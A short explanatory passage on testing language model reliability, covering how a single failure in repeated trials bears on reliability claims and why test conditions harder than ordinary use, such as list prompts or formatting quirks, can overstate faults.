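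A failure in a controlled test can be informative even when a success is not. If a model's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, ten repeats would include a failure only about 1% of the time. A single failure in ten is therefore strong evidence against a claim of 99.9% reliability on that question. Supporting the claim would take about 3,000 repeats without a failure. If a model contradicts itself when the wording is clear and the prompt contains no distractions, vaguer questions and longer conversations are unlikely to make it more consistent.

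This reasoning works only if the test is easier than ordinary use, and some tests are harder. Llama was much less accurate when asked for a list of 100 answers than when asked once, but very few users would request such a list. GPT-4's programming score fell sharply between versions because of formatting marks that a person could have deleted. Before treating a failure as a fault in the model, a researcher can ask the question again as users normally would and check whether the failure remains.
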